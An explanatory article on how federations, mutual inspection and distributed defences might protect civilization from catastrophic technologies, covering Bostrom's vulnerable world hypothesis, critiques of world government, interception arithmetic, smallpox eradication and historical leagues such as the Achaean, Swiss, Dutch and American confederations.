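# Decentralized security for civilization: how federations, mutual monitoring and distributed defence could work and fail

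## What decentralized security means and what it must withstand

Decentralized security means that many independent actors protect a civilization against catastrophic technologies, with no supreme authority over them. Proposals for it include leagues and federations of states, the division of armed force, mutual inspection, and automated defences with many owners, in which AI would do part of the monitoring. Modern weapons and biotechnology have increased the worry that a world of separate states cannot control what those states and their citizens can build, and these proposals are a response to it. Some writers conclude that such a world could survive only under a central power able to watch and stop everyone, while others think that power would itself be among the worst dangers.

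### Many centres under shared rules

The vocabulary comes largely from a dispute about American cities. Reformers in the 1950s wanted to merge the many councils, counties and special districts in a typical metropolitan region into one large government, nicknamed "Gargantua". Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), replied that the existing arrangement might be a working system, which they called polycentric. A polycentric order has many centres of decision that are formally independent of one another. These centres form a system only to the extent that they take account of each other when they compete, enter into contracts and joint projects, and have some accepted way of settling conflicts. Whether they do has to be checked in each case.

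Polycentricity also differs from ordinary delegation, in which a central government can usually take back the authority it gives to provinces. In a polycentric order, the centres hold authority that nobody granted or can revoke.

Los Angeles County supplied the working example. The city of Lakewood, incorporated in 1954, bought municipal services from the county instead of producing them, and other new cities followed. The county set a price for a unit of policing, defined as one car on continuous patrol with its supporting services. A city that disliked the terms could produce the service itself or, for some services, hire a neighbouring city or a private firm. Smog was harder to manage because the polluted air extended beyond any one city, including Pasadena, which suffered badly from it. The region set up county pollution districts, and when these also proved too small, the state government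 took on a growing share of the work. Ostrom and colleagues concluded from such cases that the body that controls a problem must have boundaries wide enough to contain it. They noted that some problems affect most of the world's population.

Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, tested the reformers' claim on police forces in the 1970s. In Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and elsewhere, she and her colleagues compared large centralized departments with small ones that served similar neighbourhoods. They found no case in which the large department did better across their indicators. For radio communication and crime laboratories, however, regions with only a few producers were more efficient. So the evidence favours a mix of large and small organizations over small ones for every service. These studies also concern efficiency in a service that can tolerate failures, such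 as a patrol missing a burglary. They do not show that many small forces could prevent an event that must not happen even once.

Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with polycentricity, and fire protection in a valley of small towns shows how they differ.

- **Anarchy** means the absence of a common authority, not necessarily chaos. Each household keeps its own buckets, and no one has the right to put out a neighbour's bonfire.
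- **A confederation** has a common body that acts on member governments and depends on them. The towns set up a joint fire board, which can ask the councils for engines and money but cannot fine a householder.
- **A federation** has a common government that acts directly on individuals within its own field. The fire board levies its own tax and fines householders, while each town still runs its schools.
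- **A world state**, scaled down to the valley, is one government that commands every engine and can abolish the towns.
- **A polycentric order** has several brigades, answerable to different bodies and with overlapping territories, which share a radio code, cover for each other and take their quarrels to an agreed arbitrator.

A confederation or a federation can be polycentric too, provided that its members keep powers which the common body cannot revoke. (The political theorist Daniel Deudney's word for an order built on mutual restraints, as opposed to anarchy or hierarchy, is negarchy.)

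### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known case for much stronger control is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

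Bostrom's main example starts with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep silent without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If governments had banned nuclear physics, dismissed researchers would have tried to guess the reason, and foreign scientists would have discovered the method independently. Once people began destroying cities, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries and searched private homes, but they would still have missed some. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear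 civil wars until too little industry survives to build another bomb.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states have only a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has only a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems where vital national interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

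Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would be large enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance or world government. People might accept a good deal of either to avoid losing whole regions. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

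A **Type-1 vulnerability** exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same effort produced a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the world would count as vulnerable, because one team's success would be enough. Easy nukes also qualify, even though no single bomber could devastate civilization, because hundreds of the people able to build a bomb would plausibly be willing to destroy a city.

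In a **Type-2a vulnerability**, the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. During the Cold War, missile submarines gave each superpower some assurance that it could retaliate after an attack, which made attacking first less attractive. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have survived fairly intact, or believed that it would. Each side's fear of being attacked could then have started a war that neither wanted.

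A **Type-2b vulnerability** needs no powerful actor at all. A great many people each do something slightly harmful, for reasons that appeal to almost everyone, and the sum is devastating. Had the climate been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating might have led to a warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. (Bostrom adds a Type-0, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilization by accident. Better coordination would not help there, since even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead.)

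People disagree about how likely any of this is. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality in 2018 and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. That is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already moving towards easily made nuclear weapons. It counts for less against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a single future invention, because the record of existing weapons would look just as reassuring the day before that invention.

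Bostrom's general remedies are far stronger preventive policing and far stronger global governance, and he holds that only near-total prevention is enough for the worst Type-1 cases. The hypothesis leaves open who should have these capacities. One candidate is a single world authority, and decentralized security is the attempt to supply enough of both capacities without one.

### The case against a single authority

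In Overcoming Bias' *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson objects that a world government's risk of destroying itself accumulates over time. He imagines a person whose mood changes monthly and who dies in the first suicidal month. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. For a government, a suicidal mood is any period of misjudgement or refusal to listen that ends in self-destruction. If one power among many destroys itself, others take over its place and resources, but if a world government does so, no one is left to take over. Hanson tentatively ranks this risk as the largest obstacle to survival that humanity still has to pass.

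Readers of the post answered that governments do not flip at random, because under a constitution a new mood must last for years before it controls anything. One reader at Overcoming Bias estimated the odds. If ruin required a suicidal mood lasting a full year, and such moods came as often as suicide does among individuals (13.42 per 100,000 a year), a world government would have a 98.67 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 26.1 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand years. The individual suicide rate is an arbitrary stand-in, but the calculation shows that although good institutions may make the danger small over a century, almost any constant risk is fatal over the much longer periods Hanson considers.

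The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, worries more about the people who would live under such a government. Throughout history people have escaped bad rulers by leaving, but no one could leave a world state. Its rulers would also not face the pressure of competing with other states for workers and investment. Somin expects the risk of dictatorship to accumulate over time. If a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63 per cent. (Somin's essay gives 37 per cent, which is the chance of it not happening.) A federal constitution might slow the process, but he points out that central power has tended to grow in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially in crises.

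A worldwide tyranny might also last unusually long. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, and the example of the West helped to undo the Soviet bloc, but a world state would face no foreign army or rival example. A post at Econlib (2005) adds that a totalitarian regime survives only if it finds loyal successors. While freer rivals exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to outside influences that weaken their faith or fall dangerously behind. Without rivals, it would not face this dilemma. These arguments do not make lasting tyranny the expected result, and Somin himself puts the probability of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's founding at far below 50 per cent.

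In the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson argue that an authority able to stop every rogue individual would itself consist of individuals, with far greater reach. The more power an office carries, the harder people compete for it, and the less likely it is that all the competitors mean well. Economists call this adverse selection. Screening out bad candidates would not be enough, because the good ones who took office would become targets for extortion. This is a strong argument against simply assuming that a world government would be benevolent, but it applies almost as strongly to the command of a superpower's army or the operators of a shared defence system.

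### How a divided world can perish

Types 2a and 2b are failures that occur in a divided world, where rivals who cannot trust each other strike first, race ahead with a technology they all think too risky, or leave a common danger for someone else to deal with. Another commenter at Overcoming Bias made this point against Hanson, arguing that war between states has been the main cause of mass destruction, so it is odd to treat abolishing separate states as the greater risk.

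Hanson's argument for dividing power holds only where the damage from a ruinous decision is confined to the power that made it, which may not be the case with large nuclear arsenals or engineered pathogens. Suppose ten powers each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of making a ruinous decision in any year. If each can ruin only itself, the chance that all ten do so in the same year is negligible. If any of them can ruin everyone, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 1 per cent, ten times that of a single world government with the same failure rate.

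Somin replies that a few major powers can usually manage shared problems by agreement, and he cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which curbed the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol is good evidence about one 2b problem, in which the parties had a broad common interest. It is little evidence about a first strike, where each side fears for its existence, and none about a small group with a pathogen. Duettmann and her co-authors favour division, but they credit the survival of the nuclear age partly to luck and to individuals such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disregarded a false warning of American missiles. They also concede that the European balance of power after the Peace of Westphalia lasted for centuries and then collapsed.

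### Three tests for any proposed order

*Does it stop small groups?* This is the Type-1 problem. The order has to reach every place where someone could build the weapon, including the territory of members who are poor, careless or hostile to inspection. Pasadena had the same problem with smog on a smaller scale. Good control within one's own borders is not enough when the harm crosses them.

*Does it restrain its strongest members?* An order that disarms terrorists but leaves its great powers free to strike first or to race each other fails this test, because it addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities but not Type-2a. It must also get members to do their share to reduce dangers that everyone's ordinary conduct creates.

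*Does it remain decentralized?* An order can fail this test in two ways. One member, or the common body itself, may gain so much power that the others can no longer refuse it, in which case the objections of Hanson and Somin apply in full. Or the members may stop cooperating and return to the semi-anarchic condition with better weapons than before. Measures that help guard against small groups make the first failure more likely, because a network able to find every hidden laboratory could also find every opponent of whoever controls it.

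## Estimating how much protection small-group attacks demand

The protection a league of states needs against small groups depends on how many people could build a given weapon, how often they would try and how much harm one successful attack would do. Bostrom argues that the near-total prevention he wants for the worst technologies would require constant surveillance of everyone.

### Bostrom's route to total surveillance

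Bostrom thinks that restricting technology and changing people's motives, two alternatives to stronger policing and global governance, can give only partial protection. Halting all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. It makes more sense to slow particular lines of work, such as laser separation of uranium isotopes, while speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. This delays the danger, but it is not a lasting solution if the protection is much harder to build than the weapon.

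Changing motives would have to work on nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that the weapon would enable one person to kill a million people, ten million, and so on up to everyone alive. Halving the number of would-be attackers saves civilization only if the number needed to devastate it lies between the new total and the old one, which is a narrow band within such a wide range.

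Secrecy and controls on materials would fail against easy nukes, and deterrence does not stop people who accept capture or death. The remaining option is to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

How closely people must be monitored depends on how long the preparation for an attack takes, how visible it is and how much it resembles legitimate work. For the hardest cases, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The system would take years to build, so it would have to exist before a threat appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week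 and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, leaving only hours or days to respond. States could build the system and leave it mostly idle, although Bostrom admits that even an idle system may make oppression more likely.

Finally, Bostrom extends the argument from one country to the world. He holds that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state must be able to prevent one, including a state that objects out of respect for its citizens' privacy. He concludes that someone must be able to make reluctant states comply. He presents this as one consideration among several, whose weight depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is, and he does not say whether such a system should be built, all things considered.

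### Complete coverage and single authority are different demands

Most of these steps concern how much of the world is watched, not who watches it. Members of the apocalyptic residual could live anywhere, so every country needs policing, but Bostrom describes preventive policing as something each state does within its own territory. Forces also need to prepare in advance, but many national forces could do this as well as a single force could.

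Only the last step, compelling the reluctant, suggests a need for a common power, and that power need not be a world government. Bostrom notes that a dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. A league that could inspect, exclude or punish its members might do the same. Bostrom also accepts that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties before it operates, and could show each decision-maker only the information she legitimately needs.

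By Bostrom's argument, a decentralized order fails if it cannot bring in the last few states in time, but not merely because it has no single head. Bostrom is pessimistic about voluntary agreement because negotiations can drag on for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

### The arithmetic of interception

A simple model shows how complete the coverage has to be:

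devastating attacks per year = capable people × attempts per person per year × success rate × (1 − interception rate)

Suppose that a million people have the necessary skills and equipment, that one in a million of them attempts an attack each year, and that one attempt in ten would succeed if nobody intervened. These illustrative figures imply an average of one attempt a year and ten devastating attacks a century. If attacks occur independently of one another, the chance of a century without a devastating attack is e^(−10), or about 0.005 per cent. Intercepting 99 per cent of attempts raises that chance to about 90 per cent, and intercepting 99.9 per cent raises it to about 99 per cent.

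The need for near-total interception depends heavily on the other numbers. With 10,000 capable people instead of a million, the world would have a 90 per cent chance of a safe century even with no interception. With 100 million, it would have to intercept 99.99 per cent of attempts for the same odds. Some of Bostrom's more modest recommendations would reduce the number of capable people. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Because the terms multiply, a tenfold cut in the number of capable people reduces the risk as much as raising interception from 90 to 99 per cent.

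Easily made nuclear weapons would need a different sum, because each success would destroy a city and not a civilization. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them attacked one city, 99 per cent interception would still leave about 80 cities destroyed, and 99.9 per cent would leave about eight. (The sums also leave out false alarms, which would be numerous in any system sensitive enough to catch almost every plotter.)

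Coverage matters as much as the interception rate. Suppose that 5 per cent of the capable people live where nobody intercepts anything. Even with 99.9 per cent interception everywhere else, the chance of a safe century falls to about 60 per cent. Perfecting interception in the places that already have it would add less than one percentage point, while raising it to only 90 per cent in the places that have none would increase the chance to about 94 per cent. A league should therefore spend its interception money first in the countries with the least interception.

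That calculation assumes attackers stay where they are. Bostrom points out that national controls on dangerous pathogens aren't coordinated globally, so bad actors could already look for the country with the laxest rules. The table shows what happens as more would-be attackers move from well-policed places to the gap.

| Interception | Share of attackers elsewhere who move to the gap | Expected attacks in a century | Chance of none |
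|---|---|---|---|
| None anywhere | – | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99% everywhere | – | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9% everywhere | – | 0.01 | 99% |
| 99.9%, with a 5% gap | None | 0.51 | 60% |
| 99.9%, with a 5% gap | One in ten | 1.46 | 23% |
| 99.9%, with a 5% gap | Half | 5.25 | 0.5% |
| 99.9%, with a 5% gap | All | 10 | 0.005% |

If every attacker moves, policing in the other 95 per cent of the world achieves nothing. Real attackers would find moving harder than that, since they need money, equipment and a place to work, and the move may attract attention. Members of a league could make moving harder still by checking the people and equipment that cross into a country outside it. These checks would keep the world nearer to the 60 per cent row than to the bottom one, though they would not close the gap.

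### Weakest links and the eradication of smallpox

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983 how separate contributions can combine into shared protection, and Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) draws similar distinctions among global problems. Sometimes the contributions add up, as when countries cut their carbon emissions. In a best-shot problem, one successful effort is enough for everyone, as when one country develops a vaccine or deflects an asteroid. In a weakest-link problem, protection is only as good as the poorest contribution. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall. The flood comes in at the lowest point, so extra height elsewhere doesn't help.

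As long as attackers stay at home, each country's interception removes its own share of the total risk, and a country may be tempted to leave the effort to others. The more easily attackers can move, the closer interception comes to a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least protected country. A country that slackens then endangers itself along with everyone else, and rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for protection in poor ones. Money helps if a country is unable to police its laboratories, but it may not help if the government thinks the threat is exaggerated or fears foreign inspectors more than terrorists.

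Smallpox is the best example of a weakest-link problem that the world solved without a world state. By the 1960s rich countries had eliminated the disease at home, but they still had to vaccinate because it could return from any country where it survived. The World Health Organization began an intensified eradication campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still endemic in about 30 countries. The WHO could not order any government to take part. It set standards and coordinated the campaign, while national health services did most of the work. The Soviet Union, which had proposed global eradication in 1958, and the United States both supplied vaccine and expertise during the Cold War.

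The campaign against smallpox succeeded without vaccinating everyone. Health workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. In parts of South Asia they sometimes used force. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Universal coverage is therefore possible among independent and even hostile states, but smallpox was an unusually favourable case. Every country gained from eradication, the cost was small, the virus had no animal host in which to survive, and its rash made cases easy to recognize. Health workers who missed an outbreak could deal with it the following month, whereas a group with a sufficiently deadly pathogen would be trying to hide and would need to succeed only once. The Soviet Union did its share in the eradication campaign while secretly producing smallpox as a weapon,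 as Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, described after he defected. The campaign had no means of detecting this.

### Limiting the damage

The estimates so far assume that every attack that gets through devastates civilization. Vaccines, air filters, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks could prevent that, so the calculation should also include the share of successful attacks that still end in devastation. If such defences cut that share to one in ten, the order with a 5 per cent gap has a 95 per cent chance of a safe century instead of 60 per cent. If they cut it to one in a hundred, the world has a 90 per cent chance of a safe century even with no interception.

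Attackers also cannot escape these defences by moving, since an air filter in a hospital works wherever someone made the pathogen. The equipment still has to reach enough people, including in poor countries, to keep losses well below Bostrom's threshold.

Critics who favour rapid technological progress mainly answer Bostrom by arguing that most dangerous inventions have several possible antidotes, and that more research in more places makes it likelier that one will arrive in time. They add that a state with total surveillance would itself be a catastrophic risk, and that having the power to prevent disasters would not give it a motive to do so. Timing is a weakness in the antidote argument. An attacker has to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so people would still be at risk even if both were discovered on the same day. The argument also doesn't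 refute Bostrom's reasoning, because a technology is not a Type-1 vulnerability by his definition if cheap protection against it works well enough. He and his critics disagree about how often such protection will exist, and nobody has good evidence about that for technologies that have yet to appear.

### Attacks multiplied by AI

AI could increase the number of attempts far beyond one a year, at least in computer security. At present a worm that tries the same trick on one target a million times will usually fail every time if it fails once. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what would happen if AI made every attempt different. Suppose that a target has n defences, that each fails with probability p, and that N attackers try independently. The chance L that at least one of them gets through every defence is

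L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If an attack must get past ten weak defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time, the chance that any of five attacks succeeds is about 0.1 per cent. Keeping the chance of a breach at that level against a million attacks takes only about 25 such defences. Two and a half times as many defences are enough for 200,000 times as many attacks because each added defence stops more than half of the attacks that reach it.

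The same reasoning makes 99.9 per cent interception look more achievable. Three independent layers that each catch 90 per cent of attempts catch 99.9 per cent between them, and three more would offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. Separate bodies could run these layers, so none of them would have to see everything. One might screen DNA orders, another supervise laboratories, and a third operate an automated defence such as an active shield.

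Attackers who learn from failure are harder to stop. If one probe always showed an attacker how to break a defence, and broken defences stayed broken, the attacker could break 15 defences in 30 attempts. The risk of detection lowers attackers' chances. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt carries a 5 per cent risk of detection. The chance that any of them succeeds is a little under 5 per cent, provided that the defenders repair everything whenever they catch someone.

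The weak point in all these figures is the assumption that defences fail independently. Layers with different owners can still share a flaw, for example in software that all the owners bought from the same supplier. If one attack in 10,000 exploits a flaw that every layer shares, about 100 out of a million varied attacks would get through, however many layers there were. Networks are also easier to protect in depth than cities, because a defender can often add another layer of software and restore a damaged system from a backup. By contrast, there may be very few layers between a person who holds a finished pathogen and its release.

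### What small groups can do now

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent evidence about novices, a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet alone, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. In the calculation above, an increase of that size in the success rate would matter far less than a gap in coverage. The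 trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or organized teams, and no direct evidence about models released after mid-2025.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that the danger from small groups is rising over the long term, citing the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person acting alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also applies the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme, unlikely scenarios can support either more governance or less, and he sees no reliable way to weigh them against each other. This is a reasonable objection to building a worldwide surveillance system based on a thought experiment, but it is less persuasive against cheap measures, such as screening DNA orders, that would be useful even if the worst weapon never appeared.

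Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is less reassured by the past. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that could cause a worldwide catastrophe. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most flames, so the planet's inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have no record of earlier accidents to warn them. But magnesium burns hot enough to draw oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist who understood this could start a fire that might spread across the planet, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which such discoveries are extremely unlikely even without stronger government. He thinks many technologists assume they live in a Friendly World without having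 argued for it.

Nielsen is reluctant to accept anything like Bostrom's Panopticon, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and leave everyone at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible. Existing surveillance agencies have little outside oversight, rarely share the work among bodies with different motives and often face no effective competition, and he finds it encouraging that all of this could be improved. However, he offers no design, and he remarks that surveillance is "much more naturally a monopoly" than computation. If he is right, an order that relied mainly on surveillance would tend towards having a single body carry it out, whatever its constitution said. Air filters and vaccines don't create this pressure, because many producers can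 make them without spying on anyone. A decentralized order therefore has a political reason, as well as an arithmetical one, to limit the damage attacks can do as far as the technology allows and to confine surveillance to the few materials and laboratories where an attack would have to begin.

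## Choosing how tightly to join: leagues and confederations in history

States that want to protect one another have many options between a loose alliance and a world state. They have to decide who commands their common forces, who raises the money, how members vote and whether a member may leave. Six historical leagues of small states left enough records to compare their choices on these questions with what followed.

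*The Federalist* (1787–88) made the classic case against loose leagues. Hamilton, Jay and Madison wrote it to persuade New York to ratify the American constitution, which would replace a confederation with a federation. In Nos. 18 to 20, Madison, with some help from Hamilton, reviewed the Greek, German, Swiss and Dutch unions. He concluded that such bodies tend more towards anarchy among the members than towards tyranny by the common government. He wrote as an advocate and his sources were patchy, and historians have corrected several of his points. For example, the Amphictyonic League, one of his Greek cases, was not a federal government. Edward Freeman's *History of Federal Government* (1863) described it as a religious association that looked after the sanctuary at Delphi.

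Switzerland appears twice in the table because French troops ended the old confederacy in 1798 and the cantons formed a new one in 1815.

| League | Duration | Funding | Voting | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achaean League | 280–146 BC (134 years) | Contributions from cities | By city; weights uncertain | Conquest by Rome |
| Lycian League | 167 BC–AD 43 (209 years) | Shares in proportion to votes | Three, two or one per city | Annexation by Rome |
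| Old Swiss Confederacy | 1291–1798 (507 years) | No common treasury | One per canton, mostly unanimous | Conquest by France |
| Restored Swiss Confederation | 1815–1848 (33 years) | Quotas of men and money | One per canton, mostly by majority | Union after civil war |
| Dutch Republic | 1579–1795 (216 years) | Provincial quotas; Holland about 58% | One per province, unanimous on major questions | Conquest by France |
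| United States under the Articles | 1781–1789 (8 years) | Requests to states | One per state; nine of 13 on major questions | Union by agreement |
| German Confederation | 1815–1866 (51 years) | Contributions by population | 17 votes in the ordinary council | Dissolution, then domination by Prussia |

### Who commands the common forces

Four small cities in the northern Peloponnese re-founded the Achaean League in 280 BC, and by 191 BC it covered nearly the whole peninsula. Its cities at first elected two generals at a time, but experience led them to prefer one, as Madison noted in Federalist 18. The general commanded the league's army for a year and could not serve two years running.

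A common commander is useful to the members only if he defends them all. In 219 BC raiders attacked the western cities and the general sent no help. Three of the four founding cities then stopped paying their contributions and hired 300 infantry and 50 cavalry of their own. The Greek historian Polybius, whose father had led the league, thought the cities had good reason to defend themselves but had set a bad example for anyone who wanted to break up the league.

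The Swiss cantons had no permanent commander. Madison wrote in Federalist 19 that they had no common troops even in war, which was nearly right. In 1647, with the Thirty Years' War close to their borders, the cantons agreed at Wil to raise a joint force of 12,000 men under a shared war council, but several Catholic cantons later withdrew. When French armies invaded in 1798, Bern received little help from the others and fell on 5 March.

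After Napoleon's defeat, about forty states and free cities formed the German Confederation, which had detailed plans for a common army. Austria and Prussia were each to supply three of its ten corps, and the Diet, a council of envoys, would choose a commander when war threatened. This army might have defended Germany against France as long as Austria and Prussia agreed, but it could not have restrained either of them, because the other members were to supply only four corps in total.

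### Who raises the money

The Dutch Republic grew out of the Union of Utrecht, an alliance that provinces in revolt against Spain made in 1579. The treaty called for common taxes, but the provinces never introduced them. Instead, each of the seven voting provinces paid a fixed share of the war budget and taxed its own people as it liked. Holland paid about 58 per cent, Friesland about 12 and Overijssel less than 4.

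If a Dutch province fell behind on its contributions, the others paid first and tried to recover the money later. Madison claimed in Federalist 20 that they had sometimes had to collect it by force. He thought this was possible only because Holland was stronger than all the other provinces together and several of them were too small to resist. In a league of roughly equal members, or a modern one with several great powers, trying to collect a debt by force could start a war.

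Historians have a higher opinion of Dutch finance than Madison did. In *The Making of a Bourgeois State* (1993), Marjolein 't Hart argued that local control was a source of strength, because many of the people who ran the towns and voted for taxes also owned the public debt. Lenders trusted them, and by 1655 Holland could borrow at 4 per cent. Decentralized funding can therefore support a large army for generations if the richest member wants it to. But each province paid particular regiments directly, so Holland could also reduce the army by stopping its payments. When it began doing so in 1650, the stadtholder William II, who commanded the army, arrested six of Holland's leading politicians and sent troops against Amsterdam.

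The United States had no member as dominant as Holland. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress decided how much money it needed and divided the sum among the states according to the value of their land and buildings. The state legislatures were then supposed to levy the taxes. Congress could neither tax individuals nor punish a state that failed to pay.

Congress asked the states for $10 million for 1782 and 1783. By the end of 1783 they had paid less than $1.5 million, or under 15 per cent, according to *Poverty and Peril*, a chapter by the historian Andrew McLaughlin. In *The Fathers of the Constitution*, Max Farrand put the total receipts from requisitions over five years at less than $2.5 million, under a quarter of what Congress had requested for those two years alone. New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the 1785 request, as Macmillan's *The Requisition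 of 1785 and Shays’s Rebellion, 1786–1787* records. The states paid only 2 per cent of the August 1786 request, according to the magazine Financial History (2015).

Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, found that the states became more able to raise money as the war ended but less willing to hand it over, although a committee of Congress blamed their low payments on poverty after the war. Each state shared in the common defence whether or not it paid, and had no assurance that the others would pay in full if it did.

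This reasoning makes it surprising that the states paid anything, yet they paid large portions of what Congress asked. Dougherty's *Collective Action Under the Articles of Confederation*, which contains this chapter, found that they contributed when doing so brought local gains. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions* (2009) found a similar pattern when it compared the troops requested from 1775 to 1783 with those the states sent. The results mostly fitted the Federalist view that states gave more when the army was protecting their own interests.

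Russell Sobel (1999), in *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism*, rejects the claim that collections were poor, arguing that they should be compared with what other governments of the time, including the states themselves, managed to collect. The states also paid a good deal that never reached Congress as usable money. They gave their own citizens certificates or paper money for interest that Congress owed, and the Board of Treasury presumed in 1787 that these payments came to over $6 million. Later that year Congress began crediting the states for certificates without first requiring gold and silver. The states sent in about $370,000 worth of certificates in 1787 and over $1 million in 1788. These helped to settle old debts, but Congress could not use them to pay soldiers.

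In the autumn of 1786, indebted farmers in Massachusetts closed the courts in what became known as Shays' Rebellion. Congress voted to raise 1,340 more troops and asked the states for $530,000, but only Virginia paid. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) concluded that the states could have afforded a national army. Massachusetts put down the rebellion with a force that wealthy Bostonians had largely financed.

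A league that relies on voluntary payments should therefore expect money for projects with visible local benefits, such as a laboratory or an air-filter factory in the payer's own country. It will struggle more to fund inspections in distant countries, which would do more to close gaps in coverage.

### How members vote

The Lycian League, on the south-west coast of what is now Turkey, gave larger cities more votes. The Greek geographer Strabo reported that it had 23 cities. The largest had three votes each, the medium-sized ones two and the rest one, and they shared taxes and other burdens in the same proportion. Strabo named six cities with three votes, so together they had 18 votes out of a total that must have been between 37 and 50. No city had more than about 8 per cent of the votes, and the six largest together could not outvote the rest. Some very small towns shared a vote, as Aperlae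 did with three of its neighbours.

Montesquieu considered Lycia the model of a good confederate republic, and Hamilton repeated his praise in Federalist 9. Hamilton also followed Montesquieu in believing that the league's council appointed each city's judges and magistrates, which would have been a deep interference in local government. Strabo's words more naturally describe federal judges and officers, whom the league drew from the cities in proportion to their votes. He added that by his time the league could no longer decide freely on war and peace, because those decisions depended on Rome. Lycia is good evidence that weighted voting can last a long time, but weaker evidence that it can survive a quarrel over a war.

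The Dutch and the Americans gave every member one vote. The Dutch provinces had to agree unanimously on war, peace and taxes, but they sometimes ignored this rule. In 1648 they made peace with Spain without Zeeland's consent, an example Madison cites in Federalist 20. Holland had only one vote in seven, but the other provinces could seldom act against it because they needed its money.

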